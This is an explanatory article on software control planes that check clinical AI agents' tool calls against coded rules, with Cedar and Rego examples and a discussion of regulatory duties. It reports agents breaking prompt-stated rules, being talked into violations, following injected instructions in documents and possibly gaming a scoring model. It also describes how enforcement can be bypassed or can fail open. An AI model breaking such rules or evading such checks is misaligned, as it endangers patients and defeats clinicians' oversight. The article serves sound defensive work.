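# Policy-as-code control planes for clinical AI: how software enforces governance rules, and how far that can be verified

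## Clinical AI agents and the idea of policy as code

A policy-as-code control plane is software that sits between an AI agent and the systems it acts on. It checks each action the agent proposes against rules that people have written in a formal language, then allows the action, blocks it or sends it to a person for a decision. In a hospital, the action might be a prescription, and a rule might require a doctor's confirmation before any order enters the record. The need for such software is recent because, for most of their short history, AI systems in clinics produced text and staff took any action.

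### What a clinical agent does

In this field, an agent is a language model that works on a task by calling software tools. Each tool call is a structured request to an outside system, with named arguments. For example, a call that creates a prescription includes a patient identifier, a drug, a dose and a frequency. The model adds the result to the text it is working from and chooses the next call, repeating this until it gives a final answer.

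Researchers usually connect such an agent to the record through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard format and interface for reading and writing electronic health records. FHIR divides a record into typed resources. An Observation holds a laboratory result or a vital sign, a MedicationRequest holds a medication order, and a ServiceRequest holds a referral or an order for a test. Software reads resources with a GET request, which leaves the record unchanged, and creates new ones with a POST request.

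*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gives a fair picture of the work clinical agents do. Its 100 tasks come from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, and the agent has 14 tools and a FHIR server loaded with the patients' records. The agent searches notes and laboratory results, interprets them, orders a drug or a scan or refers the patient, and writes up the plan. A task takes 27 tool calls on average. The best of the 12 models tested, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks in May 2026, and newer models have appeared since. *MedAgentBench* (2025), which is older and simpler, has 300 tasks written by clinicians and set in a simulated record system with 100 patient profiles. Most of its tasks need only one step, such as looking up a value or placing an order.

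Commercial products are moving the same way, with a clinician still reviewing the output. Epic, a large vendor of electronic health record software, launched a charting tool in February 2026 that drafts notes and queues up orders, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. Its competitor Oracle Health added automated order creation to its own agent this year, according to TechTarget's *Oracle Health upgrades AI agent with coding, charting features*, and clinicians remain responsible for reviewing and signing the notes. In February, hospital executives told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Health systems scale AI agents*, that most of the agents they used did administrative work. One executive, at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, said high-stakes clinical use was "still in the first inning".

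Epic plans to let outside agents connect to its software in 2027 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that AI applications use to call external tools. The Epic executive who announced the plan did not specify which clinical functions the connection would expose (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). A hospital that opens such a connection will have to decide what outside agents may do to its records.

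### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a barrier

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to write it into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts. The prompt might say, for example, never to order a drug before reading the allergy list. But the model treats the rule as more text, alongside the user's messages, the chart and the results of earlier tool calls, so the rule makes compliance more likely without blocking a forbidden call. If the model loses track of the rule over a long task, or reads a document that contains a contrary instruction, and then makes the forbidden call, the record system carries it out like any other.

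How often agents break rules stated in their prompts depends on the model and the tools. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) put the full policy in the prompt on three benchmarks and ran coded checks that silently recorded violations without stopping them. Agents broke at least one rule in 20% to 78% of task runs. On MedAgentBench, GPT-5 broke a rule in 39% of runs when it composed its own GET and POST requests, and in 23% when it had eight purpose-built tools. When a simulated user tried to talk it into a violation, the rates were 78% and 62%, respectively. Violations fell to zero once the same checks could refuse calls, but this follows from the design, because the checks blocked every call they would otherwise have recorded as a violation.

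These rates are only a rough guide to what a hospital would see. MedAgentBench has no safety policy of its own, so Hong and colleagues had language models draft one, and they counted some runs as unsafe because the agent could not supply a fact that the check needed. Stronger models also break fewer rules. On the airline benchmark in the same study, the share of runs with violations fell from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5, and newer models may well do better still. Hong and colleagues answer that a cautious operator wants to know whether certain actions can be ruled out, which an agent's usual behaviour cannot show. They seem to be right about drug orders, since a violation rate of 1% would still mean ten violations a day in a system handling a thousand orders daily.

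Another option is to have a second model judge the first one's tool calls. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained such a model in *AgentPolicyForge* and found that attacks succeeded 40–44% less often than with a policy in the prompt alone, though more than half of the attacks that had worked before would still work. Hiding forbidden tools from the agent does more. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a test of a proxy placed between agents and their tools. The rate of unauthorised calls was 48.5–68.5% with the rule only in the prompt, 4.0–37.0% with a list of permitted tools in the prompt, and 0% when the proxy hid the forbidden tools.

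### The parts of a policy-as-code system

Policy-as-code means writing governance rules in a formal language that a machine can evaluate. Kassem, Banks and colleagues (2025) add in *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* that such rules can be versioned and tested like other software. If a hospital's policy manual says "clinicians must confirm orders drafted by AI", each reader has to decide what counts as confirming. A coded rule has to name a particular field and the value it must hold, so whoever writes the rule must decide what counts in advance, and may get it wrong.

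A policy engine takes a request and the rules and returns a decision. An enforcement point holds the agent's tool call, sends the engine a description of it, and releases or refuses the call according to the engine's decision. Kassem and colleagues separate the two in their design so that an institution can change a policy without reconfiguring the software that protects its data.

The engine decides by reading attributes, which are facts about the user, the patient, the action or the context. A list of permitted tools would not be enough. In the test cases that Shang and colleagues built, every violating call uses a permitted tool, but with the wrong arguments or in the wrong circumstances. For example, an agent that is allowed to write orders might enter the wrong patient's identifier.

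The policy engine can block an agent's tool calls, but not what the agent tells the user in conversation. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which applies the Cedar policy language to recorded MedAgentBench runs, notes this limit. For example, the engine could not stop an agent from wrongly assuring a doctor that a patient has no allergies, because the agent can say so without making a tool call.

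A control plane is the layer that sets and enforces rules for the software that does the work. The term comes from computer networks, where the control plane works out the routes and the data plane carries the traffic. Kang, Yang and Amin (2025) apply it to AI in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*. In their conceptual framework, a central layer enforces machine-readable policies on what each AI module may do.

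In medicine the term also has a looser, mainly organisational sense. Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, use it for a set of rules on how hospital staff review, correct and audit documentation that AI has helped to write. They focus on American inpatient records after coding and before the hospital submits its claim for payment. By then an AI-written note may have gained an unsupported diagnosis or lost important detail. In their illustrative case, a woman develops a clot in the lung after a long flight while taking oral contraceptives, but the note on her admission mentions only the clot and the start of treatment.

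The proposal has five components: governance led by physicians, visible evidence for each generated statement, control of changes to models and prompts, monitoring, and an audit trail. People would carry out most of it. For example, reviewers would sample finished records and classify statements as supported, unsupported or indeterminate. The unsupported share, excluding indeterminate statements, would show whether to narrow a tool's scope or pause its use. Smith and Judeh have not tested the scheme. They suggest a small pilot, and say the hospital should spend its effort elsewhere if reviewers do not raise more well-founded queries before billing and later corrections and denials do not fall. Automated checks may assist the reviewers, but the scheme does not require a policy engine to intercept an agent's actions, so evidence for or against this kind of control plane does not apply to the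 kind enforced by software.

### From access control to AI agents

Policy as code is older than clinical AI agents. Access-control languages let an organisation specify who may do what to which resource, separately from its application programs. The standard example is XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language); the standards body OASIS published version 3.0 in January 2013. In XACML, the engine is called the "policy decision point" and the gate is called the "policy enforcement point". Cloud engineers later applied the same idea in Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose engine with its own language, Rego. They use it to decide whether to allow requests between services and to reject faulty server configurations before they go live.

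Work on AI agents followed in 2025. The early systems listed by Hong and colleagues include AgentSpec, which constrains the order in which an agent may call its tools, and Progent, which has a language for limiting an agent's privileges. The Cedar experiment on medical-record tasks dates from June 2026. The engines have been used elsewhere for years, but they have been applied to clinical agents for only months, and so far only in benchmarks.

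Both of the ways cloud engineers use policy as code carry over to medicine. At run time, the engine checks each action as the agent proposes it. Before deployment, a gate checks whether a given model or version may go into service, and with how much freedom. It might require a signed test report for that exact version. ClinGuard, a governance framework from Duke University, checks actions at run time. In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) contrast it with model registries, which document a system before it enters service.

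A pilot in Utah shows how the two kinds of rule differ. Since December 2025, software from Doctronic has renewed prescriptions there for patients with chronic conditions, as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported. The pilot covers 190 common medications and excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables, and a program could check this condition on every renewal. Doctors also review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication before the software handles that class alone. This second condition applies to the system's record rather than to any single renewal. Neither condition addresses the objection of the American Medical Association's chief executive, who said that using AI without a physician's input poses serious risks. In July 2026, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* still described doctors as wary.

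### An order for amoxicillin

Suppose a doctor has a patient's chart open and tells an agent to prescribe amoxicillin, a common antibiotic of the penicillin family. The agent prepares a MedicationRequest and sends a POST request to write it into the record on the doctor's behalf. The hospital has three rules for such a request:

- The patient named in the order must be the patient whose chart is open in the session.
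- The agent must have read that patient's allergy list first.
- The doctor must have confirmed the order.

The first rule compares two identifiers that are both available when the request arrives. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) limits reading in a similar way, since its main record tools give the agent access to one patient at a time. The second rule is a stateful policy because the verdict depends on what happened earlier in the session, so some part of the system has to track those events. To enforce the third rule, the engine has to receive the confirmation from the doctor's own screen, because an agent that reports "the doctor agreed" may be mistaken. Hong and colleagues therefore distinguish a confirmation step that program code imposes from one that the model starts by itself.

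None of the three rules tests whether amoxicillin is the right treatment. The second requires only that the agent has read the allergy list, so it does not block the drug even for a patient whose list records a penicillin allergy. A hospital could add a rule that compares the drug with the recorded allergies. Until it does, the agent and the doctor are responsible for catching the error.

### Five claims to check

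When the control plane allows the amoxicillin order, the hospital can rely on that decision only if five separate claims hold. These claims require different kinds of evidence, and the failure of any one can invalidate the other four.

1. The rule expresses what the hospital meant. "Read the allergy list" could mean that the agent sent the query, that an answer came back, or that the answer was complete. Whoever writes the code picks one.
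2. The engine evaluates the rule correctly. A bug in the comparison of patient identifiers would defeat a perfectly written first rule.
3. Every action passes the engine, a property that security engineers call complete mediation. At the session where Epic announced its plans, the consultant Brendan Keeler observed, in Deans's account, that software which operates the user interface can sometimes reach more of a workflow than a programming interface allows. An agent that clicked through the doctor's screens in this way would never meet a check that sits only on the FHIR connection.
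4. The data are true. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, fed faulty tool responses to agents in nine model configurations. The agents failed in 32.2–67.8% of these runs, on tasks that the same configuration had solved without faults. The figures describe agents and not policy engines, but an engine that relies on the same response has no better facts. If the allergy query breaks down and returns an empty list, a rule that looks only for a completed query will let the order pass.
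5. The rule in force is the one the hospital approved. A committee may have signed off a new version of the allergy rule while the server still runs the old one, or a technician may have loosened it during an outage and never restored it.

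## Which clinical rules can be written as code

A program can enforce a rule only if the rule depends only on facts the program can look up and compare. Clinical rules start as law or hospital policy, written for readers who were expected to use judgement. Most therefore combine conditions a program can check with terms that somebody still has to define.

### Duties in law and hospital policy

In the United States, many of the rules come from HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act) and its regulations. One section of the HIPAA Security Rule, eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, covers access, audit and transmission. It allows a hospital to open electronic patient data only to "persons or software programs" that hold access rights, which covers agents as well as doctors. An engine can check this by looking up whether the identity behind a request has a right to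 the record, and the same section requires a unique identifier for every user. The hospital still has to decide who should hold which rights.

The audit and transmission duties are less exact. A hospital must have mechanisms that record and examine activity in its systems, but the regulation doesn't specify which fields to record or set a deadline for examining them. Encryption of data in transit is "addressable", meaning the hospital must assess whether it is reasonable and appropriate, and may document an alternative. A program can easily test whether a connection is encrypted, but a person has to make the assessment first. The wording may also change. The health department proposed amendments to the Security Rule in January 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) gives July 2027 as the projected date for a final version. The law firm expects only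 some of the proposals to survive.

The phrase "minimum necessary" is harder to code. It comes from the separate HIPAA Privacy Rule, which requires a hospital to use or disclose only the minimum patient information necessary for the purpose. The standard exempts a provider's requests for information to treat a patient, but it applies to the hospital's own operations. Suppose an agent collects records for a review of the hospital's diabetes care. A program can check that the agent has this task, that the patient has diabetes and that the request is for a laboratory result. It cannot determine whether the review needs one year of results or five, because the regulation does not list the data that each purpose requires. Someone at the hospital has to write that list before the engine can enforce it.

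The department had considered lifting the "minimum necessary" standard for some care coordination. It dropped the idea from the final rule it published in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *HIPAA Privacy Final Rule Changes*. National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* reports that commenters had persuaded the department that the exception would erode public confidence in the privacy of health information. Hospitals must comply with the new rule by July 2027, and they still have to interpret "minimum necessary" themselves.

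The EU AI Act sets similar requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life, with a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The log must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains. For an agent that drafts orders, a program could check that every tool call leaves an entry with the time, the patient and the verdict. Article 12 leaves open whether the log must also keep the notes that the agent read. It is more specific about remote biometric identification systems, for which it lists the minimum contents of the log, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result.

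Article 14 of the Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, and can override or stop it. A program can check that an order has a doctor's confirmation, but not that the oversight was effective, since a doctor who approves fifty drafts in ten minutes without reading them passes the check every time.

Neither article binds clinical systems yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment also limits some of the Act's requirements where medical device law already gives equal or better protection. The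 Commission has until August 2027 to specify which ones, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). Developers also have no official standard that defines "appropriate" logging. Only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and it concerns quality management.

Hospital policy has the same mixture. Suppose a hospital lets an agent renew a patient's regular medicines but requires a pharmacist to review unusual doses. A program can check that the drug is on the patient's current list and that the pharmacist's approval is attached. But "unusual" could mean above the maximum in the hospital's drug list, different from the last prescription, or too high for the patient's kidney function. Each meaning requires a different rule, and the kidney rule also needs a recent test result.

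### What agent benchmarks specify

Nobody seems to have counted how many of a real hospital's rules are exact enough for a program to check. The nearest evidence is a study of the rules in benchmarks by Hong and colleagues, who searched papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and found 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of agents with tools. Of these, 49 state no policy, and 19 give only broad goals, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without explaining what counts as unsafe. Together, these two groups make up 85% of the benchmarks. Only seven state requirements that an observer could verify from the agent's actions, and the remaining five were too unclear to classify.

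When a benchmark has no stated policy, its designers still build their expectations into the grading. In AgentHarm, for example, an agent is expected to refuse to forge a passport, although it has no instruction to put safety above the user's request. Hong and colleagues considered recovering the missing rules from such grading data and found that tasks often conflicted. In one benchmark for sales software, two almost identical questions asked whether a sales lead should count as qualified. The designers expected the agent to refuse one as a breach of privacy and to answer the other. A hospital that tried to infer its rules from past decisions could find similar conflicts.

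Five of the seven benchmarks with verifiable requirements have general rules that cover everything the agent does, while the other two have separate rules for each task. All five test agents with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools. This is encouraging for hospitals, because people can list in advance what an agent with a handful of record tools might do wrong. That would be much harder for an agent that controls a whole computer. Even so, 20 of the 25 benchmarks for narrow agents have no such general rules. Benchmarks reflect what researchers care about, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, so the 85% does not mean that hospitals or companies lack exact rules.

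### A medical policy that no clinician wrote

Hong and colleagues used language models to draft a policy for MedAgentBench and automated the main steps so that their own views would not bias the policy towards rules suited to code.

For the first 50 rules, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a description of the record assistant and its tools and asked it for verifiable safety and security rules. The prompt did not mention enforcement. The other 38 came from System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method engineers use to work out how a system's actions could lead to harm. An automated version of the method, running on GPT-5, produced 5,138 candidate requirements. The researchers drew 205 at random, sorted them into ten clusters, and had a model consolidate each cluster, which left 77 requirements in total. They drew 20 of the 77 at random, split the compound ones to get 43 single requirements, and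 removed five duplicates.

No clinician wrote any of the 88 rules, and Hong and colleagues say the policy may not fully reflect what practitioners would impose. Asking for verifiable rules probably also raised the share that code can enforce. Because the team sampled twice, most of the hazards in the original analysis were not included in the policy. Researchers have since used language models to translate the 88 rules into code, so these doubts also apply to that work.

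### Six ways to enforce a rule

Hong and colleagues counted a requirement as enforceable if ordinary program code could plausibly guarantee it with one or more of six techniques. They illustrate the techniques with an airline agent, but each has a counterpart in a hospital:

- API validation compares the arguments of a tool call with stored facts. Before an agent cancels a medication order, a program checks that the order belongs to the patient whose chart is open.
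- A schema constraint fixes the form of the agent's output. The program rejects a prescription that has no dose unit, or that has words where the dose should be.
- Temporal logic sets conditions on the order of events. Every other tool stays blocked until a program has verified the patient's identity.
- Information-flow control tracks where data came from and where it may go. Text from one patient's notes cannot enter another patient's referral letter.
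- User confirmation comes from program code and not from the agent, as with the doctor's confirmation of the amoxicillin order.
- A response template replaces the agent's own words at set points. After an order goes through, the doctor sees a fixed summary, which the program can fill from the record.

The engine can't control what an agent says in conversation, but the template partly makes up for this. If the agent tells the doctor that it ordered 250 mg when it ordered 500 mg, the summary still shows 500 mg. Information-flow control is the hardest to enforce strictly, because data can leak indirectly. For example, a referral to an HIV clinic reveals something about the patient even if the letter contains nothing from the notes.

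Some checks also need facts that the original tool call does not contain. Hong and colleagues had to add arguments to six of the eight MedAgentBench tools for their checks to work. Once a check is in place, developers can remove the rule from the prompt so the agent has fewer instructions to follow. They may still prefer to keep it, so that the agent chooses a permitted action at the first attempt instead of having a call refused first.

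### How many rules pass the test

The team applied this test to three policies. Two came with their benchmarks, τ²-Bench (for an airline's customer service agent) and CAR-bench (for a voice assistant in a car). The third was the new policy for MedAgentBench. The team first removed statements that were outside the agent's control or were not requirements. In the medical policy, they also removed rules that the language model had invented and that the available tools could not carry out. That left 57 of the 88 medical rules.

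| Policy | Requirements in scope | Enforceable in code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline) | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench (car assistant) | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench (health records) | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| All three | 126 | 93 | 74% |

The headline figure of 74% is therefore too high for medicine, at least on this policy. The airline and car policies together reach 86%. The gap could come from medicine itself or from how the medical policy was produced, since people wrote the other two. Three policies are too few to tell which.

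Of the 93 enforceable requirements across the three policies, 88 need only the simpler techniques: API validation, schema constraints, user confirmation and response templates. The other five, all medical, need temporal logic or information-flow control. API validation alone covers 81% of the enforceable requirements in the airline policy and 47% in the medical one. A system that checks each tool call in isolation would miss rules that depend on earlier events, so a hospital may need more complex enforcement software than an airline does.

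Hong and colleagues wrote checks for 23 of the 34 medical rules that code could enforce. The benchmark already enforced one more, and the other ten needed medical knowledge that the team did not have, such as the appropriate dose units for different drugs. Code therefore enforced 24 of the 57 medical requirements, or 42%. The violation rates from their experiment with running agents include only breaches of the 23 rules the team wrote checks for.

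Hong and colleagues describe their enforceable share as a conservative lower bound, because they might have left out techniques that other engineers know. For the medical policy, the share could also be too high, because the count of 34 assumes that an expert could supply the missing knowledge for all ten unbuilt rules. That seems likely for dose units, which a pharmacist can look up, but less likely for any rule on which clinicians disagree.

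### Rules that resist code

Hong and colleagues found four recurring kinds of rule among those that failed the test. One kind covers tone and manner. A medical assistant might have to stay neutral and avoid giving medical judgement, but no field in a tool call records whether a sentence was neutral. "Your potassium is 5.9" reports a result, while "your potassium is 5.9, which is high" arguably interprets it, and the policy would have to specify which of these is allowed.

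Rules against fabrication, such as the airline policy's ban on giving information that came from neither the user nor a tool, are also hard to write as code. Code can check a number against the record if the number is in a known field. But in free text, an agent can combine true facts into a false statement, for example by writing that a rash followed a dose of penicillin when the chart shows the rash came first. Hong and colleagues suggest using a second language model to detect such errors.

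Some procedures are also hard to write as code. Temporal logic can enforce the order of tool calls, but the difficulty seems to arise when the steps take place in conversation. The airline agent, for instance, must get the customer's details before the trip details, and a program cannot easily tell when a conversation has moved from one to the other. The equivalent clinical rule would be that the agent must ask about symptoms before it discusses treatment.

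The fourth kind of rule depends on common sense. The airline agent may not offer compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it", so someone has to decide what counts as asking explicitly. A rule that an agent may prepare an opioid prescription only at a doctor's clear request requires the same judgment. If the doctor says "She'll need something stronger for the pain", that might be a request for an opioid or a remark about the patient.

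### Exact versions of vague rules

Developers can often make such a rule enforceable by strengthening or weakening it. Hong and colleagues give an example of each. To make the airline agent follow its procedure, developers could split the work between two agents, so that the one that handles trip details starts only after the other has collected the customer's details. This is stronger than the original rule but requires rebuilding the system. For compensation, they suggest a weaker but precise rule that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". This rule is still stricter than the original in one respect, because a customer who writes "I want my money back for this delay" has asked explicitly and would get nothing.

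The pharmacist's review of unusual doses shows how such choices might affect a hospital. Suppose an agent handles 200 renewals a day, 40 of them change the dose, and a pharmacist would object to three of the changes. A strict rule could send every change for review, which would catch all three, but the other 37 reviews would find nothing. A looser rule could send only doses above the maximum in the hospital's drug list. The pharmacist might then see two orders a day, but the rule would miss a standard dose that is too high for a patient with failing kidneys. Both rules would miss an unchanged dose that is below the maximum but has become dangerous because the patient's kidneys got worse.

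To encode "minimum necessary", the hospital would choose between a short list of permitted data and a long one. With a short list, the engine will sometimes refuse a result that the diabetes review needs, and staff will have to fetch it or ask for an exception. A long list avoids these interruptions but lets the agent read more about each patient than the task requires. In either case, a regulator investigating a complaint will apply the wording of the regulation, not the hospital's list, and may find that the list permitted too much even though the engine enforced it perfectly.

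Clinicians, pharmacists and privacy officers should make these decisions, because they mean choosing between extra work and residual risk. If a hospital leaves them to the programmer who writes the rule, it may not learn which choice was made until something goes wrong.

### Classifiers and training for the remainder

Some rules, such as being tactful with a frightened patient, stop serving their purpose when someone makes them exact. For these rules, developers use language models to judge or shape the agent's behaviour, and two systems do this under the name of policy as code.

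*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes a system that turns written policies into prompts for a model that classifies messages. One model picks out the rules in the documents where engineers describe an application, and sorts them by whether they describe acceptable or unacceptable inputs or outputs. Another model checks the results. The system then writes the rules into a prompt with examples, which security engineers review before deployment. A model with this prompt labels each message to or from the agent as in or out of bounds, and the software allows or blocks the message accordingly.

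Kholkar and Ahuja tested the method on two company applications, one for human resources and one for security operations, with 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each. GPT-4o labelled 68–73% of them correctly. Finding the rules was harder. The best model, o1, found 53% of the rules that security engineers had identified in the human resources documents and 19% of those in the security documents. Both models are old and current ones would probably do better, but neither application was clinical.

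The system lets a message through whenever the model labels it in bounds, even if the label is wrong. Kholkar and Ahuja call the system "default-deny", but in access control that term means that a request goes through only if a written rule permits it. The accuracy figures also count a harmful message that gets through the same as a harmless one that the system blocks. A better classifier would make fewer errors of both kinds, but the operator would still know only its error rate on a sample of messages, and an attacker can keep trying messages outside that sample.

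Madan (2025), in *ArGen*, applies the policy earlier, while the model is in training. The case study is a medical information assistant, which Madan built on a small Llama model and guided by principles from Hindu ethics such as non-harm. The assistant answers a prompt, another language model scores the answer on several principles, and coded checks look for violations of the policy. Training then makes answers with higher rewards more likely. The reward for an answer is:

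total reward = scope factor × (weighted sum of the scores) + severity penalty

The scope factor is 1 if the answer keeps to the permitted subject and 0 if it does not. An in-scope answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, with weights of 0.5 each, earns 0.85. If the same answer strays outside the permitted subject, the factor reduces that reward to 0, and a serious violation can add a penalty of −1, for a total of −1. A very helpful answer that seriously violates the rules therefore scores lower than a poor one that follows them.

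This training makes forbidden answers less likely but not impossible. It raises the average reward over many prompts, while another term in the objective keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. A prompt unlike those in training may still produce a forbidden answer. Because a language model scores the answers, the assistant may also learn to give answers that the scoring model wrongly rewards. Madan reports a 70.9% improvement over the baseline model in keeping to the permitted scope, but a hospital cannot tell from that figure how often the assistant will go outside it.

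ArGen's design also includes a run-time check that can block or rewrite an answer. In Madan's example, British guidance on antibiotics changes, and the operator adds a rule that requires a warning about resistance. The rule takes effect without retraining. Code can guarantee that a fixed warning appears, much as a response template does. Madan also claims that new reward weights would change the model's incentives immediately. That seems wrong for a model already in use, because the weights affect its behaviour only through further training.

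A hospital can also combine a classifier with a coded rule. For example, a model could label whether the doctor's message clearly asks for an opioid, and a rule could block the prescription unless the label is "yes". The engine will apply that rule exactly. But if the model wrongly labels "she'll need something stronger" as "yes", the prescription passes the check and the log records that the agent followed the rule.

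## How a policy engine decides a request

Once a hospital has an exact rule, someone has to write it in a language that a policy engine can evaluate. The language determines how rules combine and what happens when a fact is missing, so a rule that looks right can still give the wrong answer. Cedar and Rego, for example, handle missing facts differently. Researchers have applied Cedar to recorded MedAgentBench runs, and Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent. Both evaluate one request at a time, which is not enough to enforce the rule that an agent must read the allergy list before ordering a drug.

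### The parts of a request

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), most of them at Amazon Web Services, designed Cedar to be fast, safe and open to analysis. A Cedar request has four parts:

- The principal is whoever makes the request, here the agent working for the doctor.
- The action is the operation, here creating a medication order.
- The resource is what the action affects, here the patient.
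- The context holds further facts about this request, such as the class of the drug and whether the doctor has confirmed the order.

The first three parts refer to entities, which are named items with a type, such as `Patient::"417"`. With the request, the application also sends data about these entities, such as patient 417's allergies. Developers choose how a tool call maps onto the four parts. In Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, a component for agent developers, the tool's name becomes the action and the resource is a fixed placeholder.

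Every Cedar rule either permits or forbids. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine first compares the rule's scope with the principal, action and resource. If they match, it evaluates the rule's conditions. The result for each rule is true, false or an error, and the engine combines the results as follows:

Allow ⇔ at least one permit rule is true, and no forbid rule is true

Torlak (2024) calls the scheme "default deny". A forbid rule overrides every permit rule, including any added later, so a reader can understand it without knowing the other rules. AWS notes that the order of the rules makes no difference.

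### The amoxicillin order in Cedar

Two short rules cover most of the amoxicillin example:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"createMedicationRequest",
  resource
)
when { resource == context.openChart && context.doctorConfirmed };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"createMedicationRequest",
  resource
)
when { resource.allergies.contains(context.drugClass) };
```

The permit rule requires that the order is for the patient whose chart is open, and that the doctor has confirmed. The forbid rule blocks a drug whose class appears among the patient's allergies. A real policy would also restrict the principal to particular agents.

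Suppose the doctor has patient 417's chart open and has confirmed an order for amoxicillin, so the context contains `openChart = Patient::"417"`, `doctorConfirmed = true` and `drugClass = "penicillin"`. Patient 417's allergies are `["latex"]`. The action matches the scope of both rules. The permit rule is true because the two patient identifiers are equal and the confirmation is true. The forbid rule is false because the allergy list does not contain "penicillin". The engine therefore returns Allow.

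If the allergies are changed to `["latex", "penicillin"]`, the permit rule is still true, but the forbid rule is also true, so the engine returns Deny. If the order is instead for patient 418, who has no allergies, while patient 417's chart is open, both rules are false, and the engine returns Deny because no rule permits the order. The engine's response also lists the rules that determined the decision. This list contains the forbid rule in the penicillin case and is empty in the wrong-patient case. By logging these responses, the hospital could distinguish prohibited orders from orders that no rule permitted.

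### A forbid rule that drops out

Suppose the data for patient 417 has no `allergies` attribute. The permit rule does not use allergies, so it is still true. The forbid rule reads the missing attribute and produces an error. Cedar's security guide warns that the engine ignores any rule that produces an error. The engine therefore has one true permit rule and no true forbid rule, so it allows the amoxicillin, even if the patient has a severe penicillin allergy.

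One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) describes the same failure in a network rule that forbids connections to an administrative server unless a field called `viaAdminNetwork` is true. The application omits the field for outside connections instead of setting it to false, so the rule fails with an error and the engine allows those connections.

An error in a permit rule can only remove a permission, so the worst result is a refusal. An error in a forbid rule removes a prohibition, which can allow a request the rule should have blocked. Cedar's designers considered refusing every request that triggers an error, but rejected the idea because adding one faulty rule to an application with 100 working ones could make it refuse everything. Under that design, one faulty rule covering all orders in a hospital could stop every prescription on every ward.

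Cedar's response lists any errors, so the application can refuse the order when it finds one. A developer has to write that check, which seems well worth doing for drug orders. Cerbos, another policy engine, has added a strict mode that refuses a request when a condition produces an error.

### What a schema catches

Cedar's validator can find this kind of fault before a rule takes effect by checking the rule against a schema. Developers write the schema, which lists each entity type's attributes, the type of each value, and whether the attribute is required or optional. If `allergies` is optional, the validator reports the forbid rule as unsafe because the rule reads the attribute without checking that it exists.

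Cedar's guide to validation recommends adding a `has` test in front. The obvious repair is this:

```
when { resource has allergies &&
       resource.allergies.contains(context.drugClass) }
```

This version no longer causes an error, but it does not fix the problem. If the attribute is missing, `has` gives false, the whole condition is false, and the forbid rule does not apply. The engine allows the amoxicillin as before, except that the response now contains no error to warn anyone. The author needs to turn the condition around:

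```
unless { resource has allergies &&
         !resource.allergies.contains(context.drugClass) }
```

The rule now forbids the order unless the list exists and does not contain the drug's class. If the list is missing, the exception does not apply and the engine refuses the order. One Cloud Please's corrected network rule is structured the same way.

The schema could instead declare `allergies` as required, which is Cedar's default. The validator would then accept the original forbid rule because it assumes that every patient has the attribute. The rule is safe only if the application follows the schema, which Cedar does not check by default when it evaluates a request. Developers can add a check of the incoming data that would catch a patient without the attribute, but it does not confirm that data for the patient exist. Validating the rules is also optional, and hospitals need to repeat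 it whenever the schema changes. Cedar's developers have proved that validated rules avoid most errors when the data fit the schema.

A wrongly empty allergy list still satisfies the schema, and the corrected rule lets the order through.

Tests on ordinary requests can also miss errors, because Cedar stops evaluating a condition once the result is determined. One Cloud Please gives the example of a rule that should allow logins from the main site, or from anywhere with an emergency account, but misspells the attribute for emergency accounts. At the main site, the first half of the condition is true, so Cedar never reaches the misspelling and logins work. When someone with an emergency account tries to log in from elsewhere, Cedar reaches the misspelling, skips the rule and refuses the login. A schema would have exposed the misspelling when the rule was written.

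### Undefined results in Rego

In Rego, the same order could look like this:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.order_patient == input.open_chart
  input.doctor_confirmed
  not allergic
}

allergic if input.drug_class in input.allergies
```

All three lines inside `allow` must hold. A Rego rule whose conditions do not hold is undefined, meaning it has no value, and the `default` line turns an undefined `allow` into false. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains that an expression that refers to an undefined value is also undefined. If the doctor's confirmation is missing, the second line is therefore undefined and the engine refuses the order.

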